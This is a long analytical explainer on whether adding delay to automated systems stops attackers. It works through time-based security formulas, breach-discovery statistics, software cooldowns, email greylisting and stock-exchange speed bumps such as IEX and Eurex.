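# Does slowing an automated system down stop its attackers?

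## The claim that delay defeats attackers

An automated system carries out requests without a person approving each one. Examples include a stock exchange that matches orders, the bank computers that release most payments, and a tool that downloads the newest version of a program from a public store. Latency is the time between such a system receiving a request and acting on it. Engineers usually try to reduce it.

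Taking the person out removes a check as well as a delay. A clerk who reads a payment order may notice that the payee is new or the amount odd. A program checks only what it was written to check, and it acts on a forged instruction that passes those checks as quickly as on a genuine one. The people responsible find out afterwards and may be slow to react. A human-factors standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns that operators with a less active part in an automated system may take longer to respond in an emergency. A fast attacker can use the time before they respond.

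One defense against attackers is to restore some of the delay that automation removed. Exchanges hold orders for fractions of a second, banks hold some payments for hours or days, and software teams wait before adopting new releases. These measures are based on the claim that attackers' advantage is mainly speed and that delay removes it.

The claim has gained force since AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by using tools, accounts or other software) began to run intrusions. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*, quoted an executive of the security company CrowdStrike who said that human intruders run dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500, using methods that defenders already knew. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) described an intrusion that also used mostly familiar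 methods, and that investigators at Palo Alto Networks would have expected to take people about two weeks. Microsoft (2026), in its yearly defence report, wrote that AI had shortened the security cycle from days to minutes. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), however, found no major change for practical defence despite the headlines about AI.

### Holds, rate limits and batches

A hold delays one action for a set time before it takes effect. Payment holds and software cooldowns are examples. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* summarises a ten-level scale of automation that includes another at level six, where the computer goes ahead unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. If nobody can cancel the action, or nobody has a reason to, the hold only postpones the harm.

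A rate limit caps how many actions a party may take in a given time. It delays only the actions beyond the cap, so it doesn't slow an attacker who needs a single well-chosen command. Under a cap of 60 commands an hour, an agent would need 25 hours to issue the 1,500 commands it otherwise issues in one hour, unless it could spread them over 25 accounts.

A batching system collects requests over an interval and then processes them together. A request that arrives at a random moment in a ten-second interval waits five seconds on average, but the length of the wait matters little. The system treats all requests in a batch as simultaneous, so arriving a millisecond before a rival gives no advantage except right at the cut-off.

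### Time-based security

How long does a delay have to be? The usual way of reasoning about this comes from the security author Winn Schwartau. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, presented the model to practitioners, and his book *Time Based Security* followed in 1999. The idea comes from vaults, which buyers compare by how long the metal resists a cutting torch. Three quantities go into it. Protection time, P, is how long the defences keep an attacker from the goal. Detection time, D, runs from the attack's first observable act until someone recognises it. Reaction time, R, runs from that recognition until someone has stopped the attack. The defence works if

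P > D + R.

Teachers of security still use the formula. Peer to Peer (2025), a magazine for legal technologists, applied it to a bank whose alarm takes two minutes to alert the police, who take five more to arrive. So the vault has to resist a break-in for more than seven minutes.

Schwartau himself put little trust in P. Nobody can say how long a firewall will hold against an unknown attack, so he set P to zero and called the remaining D + R the exposure time, during which an intruder can act freely. If a jeweller's window gives no protection against a hammer, the alarm takes one second and the police take two minutes, thieves have 121 seconds. Schwartau advised, and repeated in an article for Times Higher Education, that defenders should speed up detection and reaction and rely less on barriers whose strength no one can measure.

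An added delay is an exception to his complaint, because a ten-minute hold lasts ten minutes, at least for an attacker who cannot get round it. In Schwartau's example of an office network, detection takes 10 seconds, notifying the staff two minutes, reaching a keyboard five and fixing the problem two, for a total of 9 minutes 10 seconds. If an intruder needs only a moment to order a transfer of money and the system holds every transfer for five minutes, the money is gone more than four minutes before anyone can intervene. With a ten-minute hold, the staff can cancel the transfer with 50 seconds to spare, but they will be too late if reaching the keyboard takes six minutes instead of five. A hold that is too short still limits the damage when harm accumulates, as when an intruder copies files one after another, but it does not reduce the loss from a single transfer.

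Real times vary from one attack to the next, and the inequality then becomes a probability. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) works this out for an attack in which harm arrives at random at a constant rate α and detection at a constant rate γ, independently of each other, while stopping the attack takes a fixed time m. The chance of preventing the harm is

γ/(α + γ) · e^(−αm).

If harm occurs after 50 seconds on average and detection after 10, the defender succeeds 83 per cent of the time when stopping the attack is instantaneous, and 46 per cent when it takes 30 seconds. Even perfect, immediate detection would raise the 46 per cent only to 55 per cent. These rates are illustrative, not measured.

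The paper does not model holds, but its model is easy to extend to them. Holding the harmful act for h seconds has the same effect as reacting h seconds sooner, so a 30-second hold cancels the 30-second reaction and brings the chance of stopping the act back to 83 per cent. When the hold is longer than the reaction time m, the chance is 1 − α/(α + γ) · e^(−γ(h − m)), and a one-minute hold gives 99 per cent. But if γ is zero, meaning that nobody ever notices anything, the chance is zero however long the hold is.

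### What the inequality takes for granted

Both versions are based on the assumption that detection starts when the attack starts. That assumption easily fails at physical sites. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, states in its handbook on protecting nuclear facilities that only delay after an intruder is first detected helps the response. If thieves spend half an hour cutting through an unwatched fence and then need four minutes to get from an alarmed door to the vault, guards who take five minutes to respond to the alarm arrive too late, even though the site delayed the thieves for 34 minutes.

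The handbook turns this into a calculation. A sensor is "timely" if an intruder who trips it still needs more time to finish than the guards need to arrive. Only timely sensors count, and the chance of interrupting the intruder is one minus the chance that all of them miss. Two timely sensors that each catch half of all intruders give a 75 per cent chance of interruption. If a third sensor with the same detection rate sounds too late, a stronger barrier behind it can make it timely and raise the chance to 87.5 per cent. Delay therefore works by making existing sensors useful. For payments, this means that a 24-hour hold that alerts the account's owner is a different defence from one that alerts nobody, even though honest customers wait equally long.

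In break-ins to computer networks, a hold of a few hours would usually expire before anyone knew there was something to cancel. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) found exact discovery times for 150 of the 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database of disclosed breaches. The average was 198 days, a rough figure given how few incidents had exact times, and the shortest was 10 hours. Only four entries gave exact times for both the theft of data and its discovery, and in all four the theft came first. Newer figures are lower but still long compared with most holds. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in cases Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025, intruders spent a median of 14 days inside before detection, and 122 days in espionage cases. These findings may not apply to payments, where a customer who gets a text message may recognise a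 fraud within minutes.

The inequality also depends on someone being available to respond. Farhang and Grossklags open with the example of an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight in 2014 and told ground control, which cut detection time to almost nothing. The aircraft landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss fighter escort because the Swiss Air Force did not fly before 8 a.m.

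A breach in September 2026 at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer group that reports security flaws, followed a similar course. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an AI agent used two previously unknown flaws to gain full control of a server within seconds. According to Columbus, the defenders took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and nine more hours to contain it. Detection was quick by the standards of the field, but a delay would still have had to keep the agent away from anything valuable for about 28 hours, nearly all of it reaction time. The institute's volunteers had to assemble in person, so a company with a night shift should do better, but R was so much larger than D that setting the length of a hold by detection time alone looks risky.

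### Three meanings of "faster"

People who say that attackers are faster may have any of three comparisons in mind, and delay acts differently on each.

Some attackers only need to be faster than a rival. A trader who profits from an out-of-date price has to reach it before its owner changes it, and a lead of microseconds is enough. Exchange speed bumps are a response to this. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* models a similar race, in which an attacker and a defender search for the same flaw. If they find flaws at rates λA and λD respectively, the defender is first with probability λD/(λD + λA). Halving both rates does not change this probability. A delay that affects both parties equally does not change who wins, so a useful delay has to affect them unequally or, like batching, make the order of arrival irrelevant.

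An attacker may instead be faster than the defender's response. Schwartau's inequality compares these two times, so absolute times matter here, and even an automated attacker can be too slow. Columbus describes an intrusion at an Argentine healthcare organisation in which an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a control blocked its first attempt, then needed 17 more minutes to extract five scrambled passwords from a central server. The staff of Schwartau's imaginary office, who need 9 minutes 10 seconds to respond, would have stopped it without any added delay, but most real offices would have been far too slow.

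An attack may also multiply faster than defenders can clear it up, as computer worms do. The effect of slowing such an attack compounds over time. If every infected machine infects one more every ten minutes, one machine becomes 64 within an hour, but if each infection takes twenty minutes, one becomes eight. Doubling the interval therefore cuts the number of infected machines after an hour by seven eighths, though the worm will still reach 64 machines an hour later if defenders do nothing in the meantime.

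Striking figures about attackers' speed often fit none of these comparisons. Kutscher reports that the median time between a first break-in and its hand-off to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The drop reflects better preparation and does not show how soon the second group finishes its work. Median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 over the last year of that period.

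### The strong and the weak form

The strong form of the claim is that delay defeats attackers because their advantage is speed. The weak form is that delay stops some attacks and gives defenders more time against others. The strong form is easy to test, because one common type of attack that is still worthwhile after a delay would refute it. The weak form is much harder to refute because it is vague, and it isn't informative until someone specifies the attacks, the length of the delay and what defenders will do with the time.

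Writers easily go from saying that delay slows attackers to saying that it stops them. An article in Cyber Defense Magazine recommends slowing break-ins with bandwidth limits, oversized files and honeypots, which are decoy systems full of worthless data. If detection takes 12 minutes, it argues, a decoy that occupies intruders for longer than that ensures that someone detects and stops them before they reach anything real. The example accounts for detection time but omits reaction time, which would add another nine minutes by Schwartau's figures. Schwartau was more careful, and wrote that his method was "not a panacea".

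The strong form of the claim, that delay itself defeats attackers, suits anyone who sells a delay or has already imposed one. It lets an exchange cite its speed bump, or a regulator its payment hold, as proof of protection without counting the attacks that got through. The weak form, that delay gives defenders time to act, suits the people who run detection and response, because the time is useless without them. People can also use it to defend a delay with disappointing results, because it is hard to disprove.

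Sellers of fast defences gain if customers believe that speed gives attackers an advantage, but they offer a faster defence rather than a slower system. Darktrace's *To be xor not to be* describes an attack in which the defender's delay was harmful. The customer isolated an infected device only some hours after the alert, probably because staff were not yet online. Darktrace blamed a setting that made its product wait for human confirmation, and wrote that its automatic response would have prevented the attack entirely.

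## How to tell whether an attack depends on speed

An attack may be fast without needing to be. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled an attacker who has a secret way into a target's computers and must choose when to use it. If the possible gain varies from year to year, it can be better to wait for a large one. If it is always about the same, as for criminals who exploit stolen card details, the best policy is to strike at once and carry on for as long as possible. These criminals hurry because they gain nothing by waiting, but they might lose very little from a few days' delay. To judge whether a delay would stop attackers, a defender therefore needs to know how much they would lose by waiting, not just how quickly they work.

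### The attacker's gain after a delay

A simple model, which is this reference's own and not an established result, gives a way to estimate the loss. If a defence delays an attack by a time d, the attacker's expected gain is

G(d) = V(d) × S(d).

An attacker's expected gain after a delay d is V(d) × S(d), where V(d) is the value still available to the attacker and S(d) is the chance that nobody has stopped the attack by then. The delay reduces this gain only if it lowers V or S. Suppose a forged payment order is worth $10,000, and a 24-hour hold gives the account's owner a 70 per cent chance of cancelling it. V stays at $10,000, but S falls from 1 to 0.3, so the expected gain falls to $3,000. If the owner never looks at the account, S stays at 1 and the thief collects the full $10,000 a day later.

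Waiting alone reduces V only slightly. Axelrod and Iliev treat a payoff a year from now as worth 90 per cent of the same payoff today, and at that rate a 30-day hold reduces its value by less than 1 per cent. The method of attack may also stop working during the hold. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that, over three years, other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of known flaws in two web browsers. Even at 5 per cent, an attacker who waited 30 days would have about a one in 700 chance of losing the method. The finding is more than a decade old, and the risk is higher wherever defenders find flaws faster.

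### Four cases

In a race, the attack's value, V, falls to zero if the defender updates first. Suppose an out-of-date price is worth $100 to whoever trades on it, the attacker's order takes 50 microseconds to arrive, and the price's owner corrects it after 300. Holding the order for 200 microseconds leaves V at $100 because the order still arrives before the correction, but holding it for 260 reduces V to zero. Nobody has to detect the attack, because the routine correction removes the profit, but the exchange must exempt the correction from the hold.

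If an attack multiplies, a delay at every step slows its growth. If the number of infected machines doubles every τ minutes and defenders need T minutes to shut the attack down, the number infected by then is proportional to 2^(T/τ). A worm that starts on one machine and doubles every 10 minutes reaches 4,096 machines in two hours. Adding five minutes to each doubling cuts this to 256, whereas a single five-minute delay at the start cuts it only to about 2,900.

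Delay usually doesn't change V for a forged payment or a poisoned software release, and defenders hope to discover the attack before it is complete. If people discover such attacks at a constant rate λ and stop them immediately, the probability that an attack survives a delay d is S(d) = e^(−λd). *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) uses the same expression for layered defences in which each barrier only has to delay intruders and alert someone.

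Finally, some attacks don't depend on speed. A backdoor (a hidden way in) that lies dormant for a year is as valuable after a three-day wait as before it, and gives nobody a reason to look for it in the meantime. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, now has its update tool wait three days before proposing a new release. *The case for a cooldown*, GitHub's explanation of the change, acknowledges that the wait does little against dormant backdoors.

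A single attack can fall under different cases at different steps. The Hacker News (2026) reported on the theft of $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange. The thieves were preparing by 23 March and obtained the approvals they needed in advance, probably by deceiving the people who had to sign. They then took over the administrator's powers within minutes and removed all limits on withdrawals. Having to prepare for another week would probably not have hindered them much. A delay on the transfer of powers would have given the signers a chance to notice what they had approved. A delay on withdrawals alone might not have helped, since the thieves could perhaps have switched it off along with the limits.

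Launching Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was the urgent step in that attack. Axelrod and Iliev reason that its makers had to use it soon because it relied on four previously unknown flaws that someone might have fixed. Once in use, it escaped detection for 17 months.

### What makes S fall

S falls only if something observable happens during the wait and someone examines it. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project whose users voted on changes to its code, lost $181 million in April 2022 even though proposals had to wait a day. Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* describes how the attacker submitted two proposals, one to hand over the project's funds and one to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, people at the project found the proposal strange but didn't realise an attack was in progress. The next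 day the attacker briefly borrowed more than $1 billion, used it to gain a supermajority of the votes, and executed the proposals immediately.

Immunefi blames the Beanstalk attack on the lack of a delay between the vote and its execution. Beanstalk did have a one-day wait, but it ended before the sudden supermajority appeared. The supermajority was the event most likely to raise the alarm, and a much clearer warning than the proposals.

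Someone must also have the power to act, and use it. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examined ten attacks on similar projects in which the attacker acquired voting tokens. Five failed, and in all five a trusted party could veto proposals or refuse to certify them. Someone also had a veto in one of the five successful attacks, on Yuan Finance, but did not use it. Ten cases are too few to estimate how much a veto helps. The paper also shows that when an attacker targeted the project Compound, the clearest sign, a sharp rise in votes for the malicious proposal, appeared only near the end of the voting period.

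Further examination may find nothing new. Security companies run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can safely watch what the programs do. *Does every second count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) found that 98 per cent of the blocks of code that malware executed in such tests ran within the first two minutes. If a scanner finishes with a new release after two minutes, a three-day wait lowers S further only if other people look at the release or the scanner tries again with better information.

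Often the other people are victims. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that a company waiting to install new software relies on less careful users to install it first and be hacked. On this view, the company's S depends on how many others do not wait. If only victims discovered attacks and everyone waited equally long, waiting would not reduce S. In practice, scanners and researchers find some attacks without anyone being hacked first.

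A delay can also work because the attacker gives up, which the formula leaves out. Email greylisting is good evidence of this. A mail server that uses it temporarily rejects a message from an unfamiliar sender and asks the sender to try again later. Kucherawy and Crocker (2012) explain in *Email Greylisting* that much spam software moves on to the next address instead, because spammers care more about volume than reliability. Some supporters had also hoped that the wait would give blacklists (shared lists of known spam sources) time to add the sender, which would lower S.

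In CircleID's *Greylisting Still Works* (2011), John Levine checked both explanations against a week of his own server's logs. Of 10,616 senders whose mail the server had deferred, 67 per cent either never retried or retried too soon and then gave up. Only 5.3 per cent were on a blacklist when they retried, and he thought even that figure was probably too high. The delay worked, but almost none of its success came from blacklists catching senders before they retried. A reader objected that many retries might have come within minutes, before any blacklist could react. Levine had found that the few senders who got through and were later blacklisted generally took hours or days to be listed, so testing the blacklist theory properly would have required a delay that was very inconvenient for email.

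### A hundred attacks

The formula gives a less obvious result when attacks differ in how soon people discover them. Suppose that 100 attacks are under way. For 90 of them the half-life of discovery is 3 hours, meaning that people discover half of those remaining in every 3-hour period. For the other 10, the patient attacks, it is 18 months. Discovery stops an attack at once, and V doesn't change. All of these figures are assumptions. The number of attacks that get through a hold of length d is then

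90 × 2^(−d/3 hours) + 10 × 2^(−d/18 months).

| Hold | Fast attacks that get through | Patient attacks that get through | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 hours | 45 | 10.00 | 45.0 |
| 12 hours | 5.6 | 9.99 | 84.4 |
| 24 hours | 0.35 | 9.99 | 89.7 |
| 72 hours | almost 0 | 9.96 | 90.04 |
| 30 days | almost 0 | 9.63 | 90.37 |
| 18 months | almost 0 | 5.00 | 95.0 |

A 72-hour hold stops about 90 attacks, and most of the benefit comes in the first day. Nearly all the attacks that still succeed come from attackers who are willing to wait. Extending the hold to 30 days stops only about 0.3 more attacks, so honest users would wait an extra 27 days to stop one attack in 300.

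Stopping 90 per cent of attacks may not prevent 90 per cent of the harm. If the 90 fast attacks are worth 1 unit each and the 10 patient attacks are worth 10 each, the total is 190 units, and the 72-hour hold leaves almost 100 of them. Multiplying the total by the average chance of survival, about 10 per cent, would give only 19, which is too low because the most valuable attacks are also the most likely to survive. V × S therefore has to be calculated for each kind of attack before adding the results.

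### Why past success overstates the value of a longer delay

In the example, a three-day hold stops 90 of 100 attacks, but another three days would stop only 0.04 more attacks. Applying the same 90% success rate to the remaining ten would wrongly predict nine. That rate describes the attacks that people discover quickly, which the first three days have already removed, so it is almost no help in predicting how many of the rest a longer hold would stop.

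Medical statisticians see the same effect in clinical trials. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, imagine a group of patients, half with a constant death rate of 0.5 per unit of time and half with a constant rate of 0.1. The average rate starts at 0.3 and falls towards 0.1, although no patient's risk changes, because the high-risk patients die sooner. After five units of time, they make up only 12 per cent of the survivors. The paper uses a fivefold difference in risk to make the effect easy to see. The discovery rates of the 100 attacks differ by a factor of more than 4,000, so their average falls far more abruptly.

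Real break-ins show some of this pattern. In the 150 incidents for which Farhang and Grossklags had exact discovery times, defenders found 23 per cent within 20 days. If they had kept finding the same share of the remaining break-ins every 20 days, they would have found 55 per cent by day 60 and 93 per cent by day 198. They actually found 33 per cent by day 60 and 72 per cent by day 198, with discovery speeding up between those dates. Real attacks don't divide neatly into two groups, but extrapolating from the first 20 days would have made longer delays look much more useful than they were.

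Lists of past attacks are also biased because they include only attacks that someone has discovered. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* uses deaths from Covid-19 to explain the problem. If researchers sample deaths up to 5 April, the only people in the sample who fell ill on 31 March are those who died within days, so the disease seems to kill faster than it does.

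Suppose that, 30 days after 100 attacks began, someone lists those that have been discovered. The list will contain the 90 fast attacks and, on average, 0.37 patient ones. A 72-hour hold would appear to stop 99.6 per cent of attacks, although it would really stop only 90 per cent. A 30-day hold would appear to stop all of them, because the list includes only attacks that came to light within 30 days. After a year the list would include an average of 3.7 patient attacks, and the apparent success rate of the 72-hour hold would drop to 96 per cent.

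Published estimates for software are open to both biases. The Linux news site LWN quotes the developer William Woodruff's estimate that cooldowns reduce exposure by 80 to 90 per cent. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) recounts that he had examined ten past attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity shorter than a week. This is good evidence that a week's wait stops many attacks of the familiar kind, but we can't infer much from it about attacks that nobody has found. Woodruff partly acknowledges this when he says that some attackers will evade detection. There is also no reason here to think that a second week would help as much as the first.

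Past success is an even worse guide when attackers adapt. If 30 of the 90 fast attackers learn to wait, the 72-hour hold stops about 60 attacks instead of 90, while the historical record still shows 90. Lengthening the hold to 30 days recovers only 1.3 of the 30 lost. The security company Datadog Security Labs warns that attackers may respond to cooldowns by making malicious code wait before it runs, and some already do this. In 2025, Aikido, another security company, caught a fake Facebook messaging tool whose later versions were set to act days after publication. A delayed trigger therefore doesn't necessarily deceive people who inspect the code itself.

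Attackers can be slow to adapt, though. In *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*, Pagani, De Astis and colleagues ran 11 samples of spam-sending malware against greylisting delays of five seconds, five minutes and six hours. The samples came from programs that sent 93 per cent of all spam from networks of hijacked computers in 2014. Greylisting completely stopped the programs behind more than half of that spam, even though the technique had been public since 2003. Kelihos, which accounted for another 36 per cent, got through at all three settings. It waited at least five minutes, the default delay in popular greylisting software, before retrying.

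The six-hour delay therefore stopped no program that the five-second delay had not already stopped. It also affected honest senders, because two of the ten webmail services the researchers tested gave up before the six hours were over. The researchers recommended a very short delay.

### Questions to ask of any attack

- What does the attacker want, and how much of it will be left after the delay?
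- If an update by the defender would remove the value, does the delay hold up that update too?
- Does the delay apply once, or at every step of an attack that grows?
- What will become visible during the wait, and how soon?
- Who will examine it, and can they cancel the action in the time that remains?
- What would the attacker change after learning the length of the delay?
- Does the evidence for the delay include attacks that took months to discover?

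## Attacks that win by arriving first: stale prices and exchange speed bumps

Of the four cases, delay is most likely to work in a race, because the attacker's gain disappears once the defender updates. Stock exchanges are a good place to test this because they record messages to the microsecond (a millionth of a second) and several have deliberately slowed themselves down. The attackers are trading firms, and what they do is generally legal, but they profit when an exchange carries out orders its users would no longer place.

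### How a price goes stale

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the prices at which people currently offer to buy or sell it. Market makers are firms that keep offers to both buy and sell, called quotes, in the book and earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread. In *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (FindLaw), a US appeals court gave the example of a firm that bids $49.95 for a share and offers to sell it at $50.00, a spread of five cents. Other investors in effect pay half the spread each time they trade, so a narrower spread saves them money.

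Suppose trading elsewhere shows that the share is worth $50.10, so the offer to sell at $50.00 is now stale. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while other firms send orders to buy at the stale price, a practice called latency arbitrage or "sniping". The exchange processes whichever message arrives first. If a buyer gets 100 shares, it gains $10 at the market maker's expense.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the race on the design of exchanges. All the firms see the same public price at practically the same moment, but the information is still valuable because exchanges treat time as continuous and process messages one at a time, so one firm always comes first.

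If five equally fast firms see the news and one of them owns the stale quote, its message to cancel competes with four messages to buy. Each has the same chance of arriving first, so the owner loses the race four times in five. With N firms, it loses (N − 1)/N of the time. Matching its rivals' speed is therefore a poor defence, because the owner loses if any one of them arrives first.

Investors end up paying for this. In the example, the market maker loses $8 on average each time the price jumps. If it stopped quoting and became a sniper, it would gain $2 on average. Market making is therefore only worthwhile if ordinary trades bring in $10 per jump, enough to cover both the loss and the forgone gain. If half the spread is 2.5 cents a share, that takes four trades of 100 shares. With fewer trades, the firm has to widen its spread. Extra competitors don't help, because with ten firms the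 loss is $9 and the forgone gain is $1, which still add up to $10.

Faster equipment doesn't help firms as a group either. A firm that buys a quicker link wins more races until its rivals buy one too. The resulting arms race makes the races shorter, but *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides that draws on the work of Budish and colleagues, describes it as one that never competes the profits away.

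### What real races look like

Races were hard to measure for a long time because ordinary market data show only the messages that had an effect, and so leave out traders who arrived too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2020) analyses every message that the London Stock Exchange received for shares in 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. The UK's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain these messages. They include failed attempts, such as orders to buy at a quote that had gone and requests to cancel a quote that somebody had already taken.

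The study found an average of 537 races per day in each of the 100 largest companies' shares, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Some margins were so small that random variation in the exchange's computers decided the result, and in about 4 per cent of races the winner's message had arrived slightly after the loser's. Races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares.

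Traders trying to take a stale quote won 90 per cent of the races, while owners trying to cancel one won only about 10 per cent. The owners did even worse than in the example with five equal firms, partly because many of them were slower. The six most active firms won 82 per cent of races, but traders outside that group had posted about 58 per cent of the quotes that the winners took.

The average race was worth only about £2. Total profits from the races came to 0.0042 per cent of all trading, or 42 pence on a trade of £10,000. Aquilina and colleagues concluded that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about this. It matters more to large investors because spreads are small too, and the researchers estimated that trading would be 17 per cent cheaper in a market without such races.

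The estimated total at stake is about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is much less certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks in London to every stock exchange in the world. The appeals court nevertheless opened its ruling by stating as fact that investors lose more than $5 billion a year. The true total could be higher, because the estimate leaves out currencies, government bonds and other markets that work in the same way.

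### Why an equal delay changes nothing

A delay changes who wins a race only if it slows one side more than the other. If a sniper's order reaches an exchange 100 microseconds after some news and the market maker's cancellation arrives after 107, an exchange that holds both for 350 microseconds will act on them at 450 and 457, so the sniper still wins by 7 microseconds.

The best-known speed bump seems to contradict this. IEX, a US stock exchange, sends every incoming message through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays it by 350 microseconds. Market makers' cancellations go through the coil as well, so it doesn't help a market maker outrun a sniper.

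The coil works because it delays incoming orders but not IEX's own computers, which read prices directly from other exchanges and use a formula to judge when a price is about to move. They can then reprice or cancel a stale quote on the market maker's behalf. Suppose a sniper's order arrives at IEX 200 microseconds after a price changes elsewhere, and IEX needs 400 microseconds to receive the new price and finish its calculation. Without the coil, the sniper would beat IEX by 200 microseconds. The coil adds 350 microseconds to the order's travel time, so it takes effect at 550 microseconds, 150 after IEX has finished.

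According to figures the court quoted, information takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, so the coil's 350-microsecond delay gives IEX time to receive price updates from even the most distant of them. A much shorter coil would often let orders arrive before those updates, and making it much longer would only keep customers waiting.

IEX's own records suggest that the formula picks out the right moments. In its stock market, 24 per cent of trading took place in the 0.007 per cent of the day when the formula detected an unstable price, or about 1.6 seconds of a normal trading day. In an earlier ruling, an appeals court took this concentration as evidence of latency arbitrage, because hardly anyone except latency arbitrageurs can time orders so precisely.

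There is also some evidence that the wider market benefited. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) cites a study by Hu (2019), which found that spreads narrowed by about 3 per cent after IEX became a full exchange in 2016. Le Moign classes IEX's delay as equal for everyone and says that such a delay should have little effect. The undelayed repricing could plausibly explain the effect, although in 2016 IEX applied it only to orders that it did not display publicly.

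### Delaying some orders and not others

Other exchanges produce the same imbalance more directly, by delaying orders that would trade immediately against a quote already in the book while letting market makers post and cancel quotes without delay. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (Khapko and Zoican, 2019) reproduces a list of the speed bumps in use at the time, which shows how varied they were.

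| Exchange | Introduced | Messages delayed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX (US) | 2013 | All | 350 microseconds |
| Aequitas NEO (Canada) | March 2015 | Orders that trade against a quote | 3–9 milliseconds |
| TSX Alpha (Canada) | September 2015 | Orders that trade against a quote | 1–3 milliseconds, random |
| Thomson Reuters (US) | June 2016 | All except cancellations | 0–3 milliseconds |
| NYSE American (US) | July 2017 | All | 350 microseconds |
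| Eurex (Germany) | June 2019 | Orders that trade against a quote | 1 or 3 milliseconds |

Khapko and Zoican also tested the principle in a laboratory, where they could observe spending on speed, which firms on real exchanges keep secret. They recruited 56 management students in Toronto to play in groups of three. In each of 32 rounds, a stale price worth 100 units of play money appeared, and the first student whose order arrived won all of it. A computer playing the market maker tried to cancel the price first, which took five seconds on average. Before each round, the students could spend part of a small budget on faster orders.

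The rules of the game show how much an unequal delay changes the odds. If no student buys speed, all four players take five seconds on average and the market maker escapes one time in four. When only the students' orders have to wait an extra d seconds, the chance that the market maker loses is

(3/4) · e^(−d/5).

A two-second delay therefore raises the market maker's chance of escape from 25 to 50 per cent. If all three students buy the fastest technology, which cuts their average to half a second, the market maker escapes 3 per cent of the time without the delay and 35 per cent with it. If the market maker also has to wait two seconds, its chance of escape returns to 25 per cent without the fastest technology and 3 per cent with it.

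The students behaved roughly as this suggests. Without a speed bump, they spent 75 per cent of their budgets on speed. A delay that exempted the market maker cut this spending by 20 per cent, and making the delay two seconds longer cut it by about 8 per cent more. An equal delay for everyone had little effect. Spending stayed high even with the unequal delay, because it didn't stop the students from racing each other for the stale quotes that remained.

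The experiment used students, delays of seconds and a computer that could not learn, so its percentages probably don't carry over to real markets. The contrast between equal and unequal delays is more convincing, because the theory predicts it. Khapko and Zoican also cite research by Shkilko and Sokolov, which found that trading conditions improve when rain disrupts the microwave links that the fastest traders use between Chicago and New York. Rain acts like an unequal speed bump, because it slows the firms that pay for microwave links but not those that use cables.

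Random delays are harder to judge because they could either weaken or strengthen the incentive to invest in speed. If each order gets its own delay of between one and three milliseconds, a firm with a lead of 10 microseconds over a rival beats it only 50.5 per cent of the time, so the lead seems worthless. Khapko and Zoican's model predicted that firms could still spend more on speed, because randomness gives them a chance of getting ahead of rivals who draw a longer delay. Their experiment with students found no significant difference in spending either way.

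### TSX Alpha

The first unequal delay on a real exchange to attract much study had a disappointing result. In September 2015, TSX Alpha in Toronto began to hold orders for a random one to three milliseconds. Traders could avoid the delay by paying an extra fee and meeting a minimum order size, an option that suited market makers. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017), whose results Le Moign summarises, found that spreads widened by 0.6 hundredths of a per cent, or 60 cents on a trade of $10,000. That is more than the whole cost of latency arbitrage in the London data.

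The likely reason is that the delay held up investors as well as snipers, and the market makers used their head start against both. A pension fund buying a large number of shares often has to send orders to several exchanges at once. While its order to Alpha was delayed, market makers there could see its orders go through on other exchanges, guess that another was coming and withdraw their quotes.

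Anderson, Andrews, Devani, Mueller and Walton (2018) studied the same change and found no effect on the spread. According to Khapko and Zoican, they also found that frequent users of Alpha completed more of their orders, and in larger sizes, than occasional users. The two studies are hard to reconcile, partly because the exchange changed its fees when it introduced the delay. The safest reading is that the delay did not help the market as a whole and may have harmed it slightly.

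### Eurex

Results from Germany were better. In June 2019, the derivatives exchange Eurex began delaying incoming orders for French share options by three milliseconds if they would trade immediately. A share option is the right to buy or sell shares at a set price by a set date. Euronext in Paris trades almost the same volume of these options and added no delay, so Le Moign compared the two exchanges over the five months before the change and the seven months after it.

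After the change, the gap between the best displayed prices on Eurex narrowed by 15.9 per cent. The effective spread, which is based on the prices at which people traded, fell by only 0.6 per cent, so investors saved very little. Trading volume fell by 5.1 per cent, perhaps partly because snipers made fewer trades.

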